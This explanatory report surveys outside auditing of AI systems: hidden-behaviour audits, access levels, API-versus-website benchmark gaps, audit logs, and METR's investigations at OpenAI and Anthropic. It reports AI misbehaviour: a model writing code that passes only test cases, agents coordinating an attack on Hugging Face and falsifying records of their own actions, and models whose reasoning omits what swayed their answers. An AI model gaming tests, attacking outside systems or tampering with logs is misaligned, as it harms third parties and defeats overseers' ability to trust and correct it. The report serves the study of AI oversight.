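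The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and in 52 to 58 percent with the best tools, which were all black-box. These tools used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, then made the audited model continue a piece of plain text, write the user's side of a conversation, or start its reply with chosen words.

Tools that used the model's internal activity did worse. They helped on the easiest group of models, raising the success rate from 40 to 47 percent on average, but slightly lowered it on models with tougher training against confession. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22 percent. It made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

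The agent often failed to use what the tools showed it, so this result may be weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues than it appears. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. A skilled human or a stronger agent might have learned more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that tool design may matter less as agents become more capable.

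The winning tools also work only if the company lets the auditor do things a chat window doesn't allow, such as choosing the first words of the model's reply. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

### Describing what an auditor gets

The label "black-box" leaves out much of what an auditor needs to know before starting work, so Charnock and colleagues classify access along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine model access and information into three levels. Their classification covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

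| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, possibly including the model's written reasoning and versions without safeguards | Minimal, such as the hidden instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, such as word probabilities, some internal activity and fine-tuning | Substantial, such as the company's test methods and the accuracy of its filters | A significant jump in capability |
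| AL3 | White-box, including all internal activity, gradients and direct tests of the filters | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The boundaries between access levels differ from those of Casper and colleagues, who count fine-tuning as white-box access. Two auditors who both report "grey-box access" may therefore have had quite different kinds of access, so an audit report should list what the auditor could do.

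At the lowest level, a company might only answer yes or no to questions about its own tests. OpenAI, for example, told evaluators at METR that their findings did not contradict its own. At the highest level, evaluators could read the company's full test reports and check for themselves.

Time is the third part of the classification. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. If testing runs longer, however, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested. Companies have also set their own terms for access in real investigations.

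The three levels rise with the danger a model might pose. Goyal and colleagues want rules to start from the purpose of the audit instead, and to specify access, data and compute together. Bucknall and Trager (2023) support that approach in *Structured Access for Third Party Research*. They interviewed AI researchers and studied published safety research, and found that the access people needed varied greatly with the subject. For a fairness audit, a rule might guarantee 2,000 queries per group through an API. To check that a company is reporting its model's real answers, auditors would also need to see inside the model or run it themselves.

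## ChatGPT tested through its API and through its website

An auditor with enough queries can measure how a model answers through its API. But most people use ChatGPT through its website or app, where OpenAI adds hidden instructions, content filters, web search and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. An API test is good evidence of how ChatGPT answers these users only if the additions barely change the answers.

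Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They asked it 401 multiple-choice questions through OpenAI's API and through chatgpt.com, with web search on and off. They asked each question three times under each of the four conditions and collected all 4,812 replies within a week.

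The researchers' software opened a new browser session for each question on the website, so no reply could depend on an earlier one. They did not try to copy the website's hidden instructions into the API, because they wanted to compare the two interfaces as people normally encounter them.

### The questions and the measures

About half the questions came from BBQ, a bias benchmark that appears in many companies' system cards. *BBQ* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes 58,492 questions made from hand-written templates, each inspired by a documented bias. The short version of a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The longer version adds facts that determine the answer, so "can't be determined" is wrong. A model can therefore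 fail by guessing from a stereotype or by always answering "can't be determined".

BBQ's creators proposed bias scores as well as accuracy. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), these scores run from −100 to +100 and measure whether a model leans towards stereotyped answers. Encarnación and colleagues reported only accuracy, so their results cannot show whether one interface gave more prejudiced answers or just made more mistakes.

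The other questions came from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. Most of the questions have two options, and some have up to four. In one, a writer argues that most Chinese people never meet foreigners and so could hardly discriminate against them, and the model has to identify whether the passage shows bias. Questions like this test whether a model recognises a problem but don't measure whether it would help someone cause one.

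The researchers drew 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, with equal numbers from each category. They measured five things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of replies that match the benchmark's answer, leaving out refusals.
- **Consistency** is the share of questions that get the same answer in all three runs, whether right or wrong.
- **Similarity** is how close two replies are in wording and in meaning. For wording, the researchers divided the number of different words that appear in both replies by the number that appear in either. For meaning, they used a separate AI model to compare the replies.
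- **Citation** covers how often a reply links to a web page, and which pages it links to.
- **Abstention** is the share of replies in which the model declines to choose any of the options.

### Accuracy and consistency

| Benchmark | Interface | Search | Accuracy | Questions with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| BBQ | API | Off | 81.9% | 13.1% |
| BBQ | API | On | 77.8% | 19.2% |
| BBQ | Website | Off | 79.1% | 14.7% |
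| BBQ | Website | On | 75.9% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench | API | Off | 88.5% | 6.4% |
| SafetyBench | API | On | 80.6% | 12.8% |
| SafetyBench | Website | Off | 85.9% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench | Website | On | 84.4% | 8.4% |

Without search, the website scored 2.8 points below the API on BBQ and 2.6 points below it on SafetyBench. The difference was statistically significant for the two benchmarks combined and for SafetyBench alone, but not for BBQ alone.

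On SafetyBench, the odds of a correct reply from the website were 0.53 times the odds from the API. The paper describes the website replies as "roughly half as likely" to be correct, which makes the gap sound much larger than it was, because odds are not probabilities. If the API answered correctly 90 percent of the time, its odds would be 9 to 1. The website's odds would then be about 4.8 to 1, or 83 percent correct.

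Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 7.9 points. The largest drop was for the API on SafetyBench, which left it 3.8 points behind the website. An auditor comparing the two interfaces on SafetyBench would therefore find the API more accurate with search off and the website more accurate with search on.

The experiment does not explain why search hurt. Encarnación and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models are poor at judging when to search. No web page could reveal which of two invented people disliked using a phone, but a search might turn up generalisations about grandfathers.

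Search also made answers less consistent, except on SafetyBench through the website. In the worst case, the model's answers to 21 percent of questions varied across three runs. The overall difference in consistency between the API and the website was not statistically significant.

Some of this variation is chance. To separate it from the effect of the interface, the researchers compared replies in pairs. On BBQ without search, two API replies to the same question disagreed 8.9 percent of the time, two website replies 10 percent, and an API reply and a website reply 13 percent. Disagreement was also higher between the interfaces than within either one on the other benchmark and with search. If the interface made no difference, the three rates should have been about the same.

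Average accuracy hides much of this disagreement. If, out of 100 questions, the website alone gets eight wrong and the API alone gets another five wrong, their scores differ by only three points even though they disagree on 13 questions.

### Explanations, sources and refusals

ChatGPT also explained its answers differently through the API and the website. On SafetyBench without search, 39 percent of API replies gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5 percent of website replies. Even among replies that included an explanation, an API reply and a website reply were less similar in meaning (0.63 on average, where 1 is identical) than two API replies (0.80) or two website replies (0.86). Scoring only the chosen option would not detect these differences, although a person who asks for advice mostly reads the explanation.

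With search on, only about 4 percent of the pages cited for a question appeared in replies from both the API and the website. For a question about verbal abuse, both chose the right answer, but the website cited HelpGuide and Psychology Today and the API cited Netsweeper. The researchers did not assess the quality of the sources. They also did not report how many pages two runs through the same interface had in common, so some of the mismatch may come from ordinary variation between searches.

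The evidence on refusals is the weakest. The model refused six times, on four BBQ questions, and it refused only one of those questions through both the API and the website. It did not refuse any of the four every time it was asked. Encarnación and colleagues conclude that a safeguard is "functionally useless" if a user can get past it by asking again.

Repetition does weaken a safeguard. If a model refuses a dangerous request 90 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer. But six refusals of questions from a bias test are weak evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests.

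### How far the results extend

The study covers one OpenAI model during one week, and OpenAI has since released newer models. All the website users were logged out, so the results do not cover saved memories, personal settings or paid accounts. The questions were short and had fixed options. Both benchmarks are public, so some of the questions may have been in the model's training data.

Other researchers have also found gaps, but not always in the same direction. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compares seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks. All seven had higher average scores through the API, by 3.4 points overall. On BBQ, however, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.9 percent on the website and 91.5 percent through the API, the reverse of what Encarnación and colleagues found.

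The two teams also got different API scores for this model on BBQ, 81.9 and 91.5 percent. This gap is far larger than the one either team found between the API and the website. The teams used different samples of questions and different scoring methods, which may explain much of this gap. A BBQ score is therefore hard to interpret without details of how the testers obtained it.

The choice of interface can also change which model scores higher. In the seven-system comparison, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ through the API but lost to it on the website. A company that used the API scores to choose a chatbot for its staff to use on the website would have picked the model that did worse there.

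The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average accuracy gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably close the gap either. The instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that both interfaces used exactly the same version of each model.

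Differences between the API and the website can be much larger in longer conversations. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions they used are meant for evaluating the models in ChatGPT.

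ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, through the API as on the website. It suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. ChatGPT-5 looked safer through the API than on the website, but the gap was smaller. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

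The API also changed over time. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. In October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the opposite under the same model name. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a similar difference between the API and the website for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In November 2025, the model's answers endorsed a pseudoscientific claim about equally strongly through both interfaces. In a later round of tests, its API answers still endorsed the claim, but its website answers rejected it.

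A high API score on a safety benchmark therefore does not show that the website is equally safe. Auditors cannot correct for the difference by subtracting a few points, because its size and direction vary. But a gap of two or three points on multiple-choice questions is poor evidence that the website is dangerous. API tests are still the right tests for a firm that builds its own product on the API, and they can reveal dangerous abilities. If a model tested through the API explains how to make a weapon, it is capable of giving that explanation even if the website's filters block it.

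In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidelines for automated benchmark tests of language models. Encarnación and colleagues warn that if the guidelines rely on API access and focus on accuracy, evaluators will miss the other differences their study measured between the API and the website. The researchers want evaluators to test the public interface too, and to report repeated runs, search settings, citations and refusals.

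### Why the product differs from the model

Neumann and Singh describe a *cascade*, in which the parts of an AI system pass information to one another and their effects build up. The parts can change a reply in several ways:

- Web search adds information.
- Hidden instructions change how the model handles a request.
- Memory adds facts about the user.
- Filters remove material.
- Formatting rules change how the reply looks.

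These effects can strengthen each other or cancel out. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with soup. A cook can take an ingredient out of a salad, but in a soup the ingredients have blended, and the bad taste may come from their combination. Parts of the system can also switch on only for certain requests, so two users may be using different combinations.

OpenAI controls nearly everything between its model and the ChatGPT website, so outsiders know which company to ask even if they don't know which part changed an answer. Responsibility is much less clear when several firms supply the parts.

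Neumann and Singh give the example of a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee types, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The chatbot then goes through four steps:

1. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late.
2. An outside AI service analyses the case and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
3. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it, with the employee's details, to an openly available language model.
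4. The model writes a therapeutic reply to someone in crisis.

An employee's remark about a stressful day leads to a formal report and a high-priority case. Suppose the employee later loses a promotion because of the report and wants to know who is to blame. The model's developer can point out that the model's reply suited the crisis described to it. The firm behind the AI service can argue that it tested its classifier on single messages, not on weeks of work correspondence. The employer can reply that it bought a crisis detector and relied on the result.

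All three may be telling the truth. The service might not have detected a crisis without the extra messages, or even with them if the threshold had been stricter. Either change could have prevented the report, but different firms control the messages and the threshold, and each may be unaware of what the other has done.

A model audit would probably find no fault, because the model responded sensibly to what it received. An application audit might show that the chatbot files too many reports, but Neumann and Singh argue that such audits often cannot identify the cause. Access to the language model's weights would not help much either, because the mistake happened before the model received the case.

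A law could make the employer answer to the employee regardless of which part failed, but the employer would still have to find out what to fix and whether a supplier should pay. Neumann and Singh illustrate this problem with an invented case and call for research on tracing how parts affect one another, but they do not offer a tested method.

### Keeping a record of changes

Audit trails of the kind that Ojewale and Suresh designed are one proposed remedy. A company that builds on someone else's model would record:

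| Stage | What the company would log |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Its name and version, where it came from, licence restrictions, intended and prohibited uses, and who approved it |
| Adapting and testing it | Versions of the training data, instructions, search indexes and filters; test results and what the tests covered; who authorised release and which requirements they waived |
| Putting it into service | Which version went live, when and where; its settings and connected tools; who could change it or restore an earlier version |
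| Running it | When people used it, when filters intervened, what complaints arrived, who handled them and what they decided |

Developers of the underlying models would keep a similar record of their training data, training runs and release decisions.

Each entry carries a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so the codes no longer match if someone alters an old entry. A company that controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later code. The design allows entries to carry digital signatures and timestamps from an outside service, which help guard against this, but the codes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

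Firms may not want to show each other their full logs. A supplier could publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few details such as the model's version number. The employer could then check that its own records match the supplier's without seeing any trade secrets.

In the mental health case, a complete trail across the firms would show which version of the classifier was running, what threshold it used and who had approved adding work messages. It would not prove that the messages caused the report because, as Ojewale and Suresh acknowledge, a log establishes the order of events, not their causes. If the supplier had kept that version of the classifier, an investigator could use the log to reconstruct the system, remove the work messages and see whether the classifier still detected a crisis.

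Privacy is another difficulty, especially when the records concern employees' mental health. The researchers recommend logging information about messages rather than their full text where possible. They also warn that companies could use the logs to monitor workers, and want every inspection of a log to be recorded.

The software shows that companies can collect such records without rebuilding their systems. The researchers have not yet tested whether the records lead to better investigations. A log that only OpenAI could read would not help an outside auditor of ChatGPT.

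### Who seems to be asking

An auditor's identity can also affect the answers. Some AI tools pass the user's identity to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends the model a logged-in user's email address. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the non-profit AI lab Transluce, tested whether this information affects a model's answers and reported the results in *user awareness in frontier models* (August 2026).

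The researchers gave Claude 280 user identities, divided equally into four groups:

- prominent people in AI;
- invented people with the same employers;
- celebrities from other fields;
- invented members of the US public.

Claude then carried out tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded replies and responded to borderline requests.

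The average effects were small. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower with prominent AI figures than with members of the public. It also graded replies 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale with prominent AI figures. On average, it refused both groups' requests about as often.

A few names had larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious for the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers found no sign that anyone they named had sought special treatment.

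They also tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. In 22 of them, stated confidence was lower than with ordinary names, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The newest GPT and Claude models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, even when it affected their answers, so an auditor who read the reasoning would usually miss the effect.

A shift of one or two points would not change the conclusion of most audits. The tests mainly measured what models said about themselves and how they judged text, not what they did in long or important tasks. In an early trial, the researchers found no effect on some more clear-cut tasks, such as judging whether a model had cheated. But an auditor who logs in with a work address from a well-known safety organisation takes an unnecessary risk, because an ordinary-looking account is easy to set up.

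No account can represent every user, though. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested how three models' accuracy, truthfulness and refusals varied with a user's English proficiency, education and country of origin, and concluded that the models' failures fell disproportionately on vulnerable users. An auditor who writes fluent English from an American university could easily miss such failures.

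### Sampling real conversations

One way to avoid these problems is to study conversations that people have already had with a chatbot. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), two researchers disagree about how useful this would be. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and should sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking."

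Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the user-identity study, is less convinced by sampling random conversations for people to evaluate, because he thinks it does not help auditors anticipate problems.

Chiodo's approach suits Encarnación and colleagues' question of whether a product behaves as well in use as it did in tests. Real conversations reflect the website's filters and the user's settings, and they include questions that a tester might never think of. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found that tests based on artificial queries underestimate how much real users vary.

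Steinhardt's objection matters most for rare or new dangers. If a model could help someone make a weapon but nobody has yet asked it to, even a very large sample of conversations would contain no sign of the danger, so auditors would have to ask the model for that help themselves.

Sampling also requires access to private conversations, which are mostly stored on OpenAI's servers. Outsiders can ask volunteers to donate theirs, but volunteers may differ from other users. An auditor would need OpenAI's cooperation to draw a random sample from all ChatGPT users.

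## Outside investigators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier developers control access to their unreleased models, training records and staff, and OpenAI also controls access to its users' conversations. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each let investigators from the non-profit METR work on company premises and see some of what outsiders normally cannot. METR took no payment from either company. Both companies had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report before publication. According to the investigators, OpenAI removed little that mattered to their conclusions, while Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

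### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with one another and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt worked for METR under contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) addresses seven agreed questions, including how the agents worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with records of their own actions.

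OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The report therefore has a lot of detail about the agents but very little about the company, and readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI investigated the incident competently or whether its planned fixes are any good.

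The visit was supposed to last from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators then sent OpenAI a first report in which they raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again for 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that the broader data greatly strengthened the report. The extra time also let them correct mistakes. For example, until the third visit they thought a recurring term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

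By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not change one detail of the situation and see whether the model would do the same thing again.

The three investigators did not have time to read so many long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of those the investigators evaluated and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing.

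OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some figures. Wijk and colleagues write at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

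OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on their work. The investigators did not see this report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so OpenAI could point to an independent investigation that had not checked the company's own account.

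METR has since described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require. According to the technology news site The Decoder, independent researchers would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts, or have working copies of the environments in which the agents ran;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI tools, for example to find out how often similar incidents happened during training.

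An even more thorough investigation would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how that data influenced the model's behaviour. METR also considers narrower early investigations useful because they could give the public basic facts sooner.

Anthropic has had security incidents of its own. It attributes two of them, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, to poor operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It planned to have METR review them independently.

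### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR investigated the company's research rather than a single incident. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. A large speedup could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 27 person-weeks, compared with 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a METR summary quoted in Mowshowitz's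 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) This review went well beyond the short checks of single systems that Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025, but it covered only one question about the company.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

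The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score. Bot Mutiny gives the details. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

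METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

### The missing evidence

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Under the agreement, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

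According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to faster progress. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR and took part in the OpenAI investigation, but did not take part in this one or see the unredacted report.

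The table helps readers see where evidence is missing, but they can't use it to check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. This is a serious limitation because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to put it together. The public therefore has to rely most on trust in METR for the findings that required the most judgement.

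A dispute over the 80 percent estimate shows the difficulty. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this extra computing power explains a large part of the speed-up. Tadepalli uses a model in which

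software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI had the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers, progress would speed up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, with no extra computing power. If the company also quadrupled its computing power, the speedup would be fourfold. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the growth in computing power is counted separately.

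METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and may have a good answer. But its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether the 80 percent already accounts for this effect.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. The company wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report that it probably already has.

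Cotra also works out what a doubling would imply about Anthropic's researchers. A model's capabilities depend on both computing power and better software, so if software alone had doubled the overall pace, software would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times. Squaring magnifies errors, so a modest uncertainty in METR's estimate becomes a large one in Cotra's.

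### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR's access also let it compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version that contained more information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

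Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to check one of Anthropic's leading indicators and got a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but readers could not have known how close that estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that objection.

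Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

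Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that the reasons for keeping trade secrets out of a published report did not justify withholding them from a committee that would receive them in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request is a useful test of Anthropic's reasoning because the committee could check METR's work without helping a competitor, as long as it kept the report secure.

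### The terms side by side

| | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about agents' behaviour in one incident | How far AI speeds up the company's research |
| Duration | Six days on site, over three visits | Eleven weeks |
| Investigators | Three people | Equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
| Access | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts, and answers from staff; no queries to the main model | Internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use; the private risk report; about 15 interviews |
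| Company's redaction right | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether findings depended on them |
| What the company removed | Many quotations of agents' reasoning and some figures | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Publication | 26 August 2026 | 5 November 2026, with a review of part of the August risk report |

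METR had far more time and broader access at Anthropic, but readers can check less of the result. The reason may be what was investigated more than how open either company is. The investigators at OpenAI were mostly studying what agents had done during one week in July, whereas a rival could learn from Anthropic's figures how to build better models. Two investigations are too few to show how either company usually behaves.

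### From visits to embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a more permanent arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

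Anthropic first named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an outside evaluator. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

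METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. The METR team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

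News reports described METR's freedom to publish differently. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, because a company can let an evaluator publish a conclusion while removing the evidence for it. This is largely what happened with the acceleration assessment, most of which METR did before Anthropic announced the October terms.

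OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI gives each assessor access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model from different points in training.

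Apollo's pilot has the most detailed public terms of those that Mowshowitz quotes. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's intentions;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not make them do so;
- they have not tried to during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

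Apollo faces an extra restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a team ignored a warning from a monitoring system. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but it also lets the company keep a true account out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently.

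METR's first OpenAI assessment covers only the company's largest training run yet to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, within agreed limits on access and resources. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.

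Goodfire will examine models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The two companies therefore differ mainly in how they give evaluators access. Anthropic promises METR's team something close to an employee's general access, while OpenAI grants access separately for each assessment. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different promise, its commitments under the voluntary White House accord on AI.

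An evaluator with narrow access may still do excellent work on the chosen question. But unlike an employee, an evaluator who has to justify each request probably can't follow up a chance remark or look through a project the contract doesn't mention.

### Why put evaluators inside

Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to the staff responsible. They can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and notice problems that its own staff have missed. Anthropic adds in its October announcement that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. An evaluator can examine the confidential evidence and tell the public what it shows.

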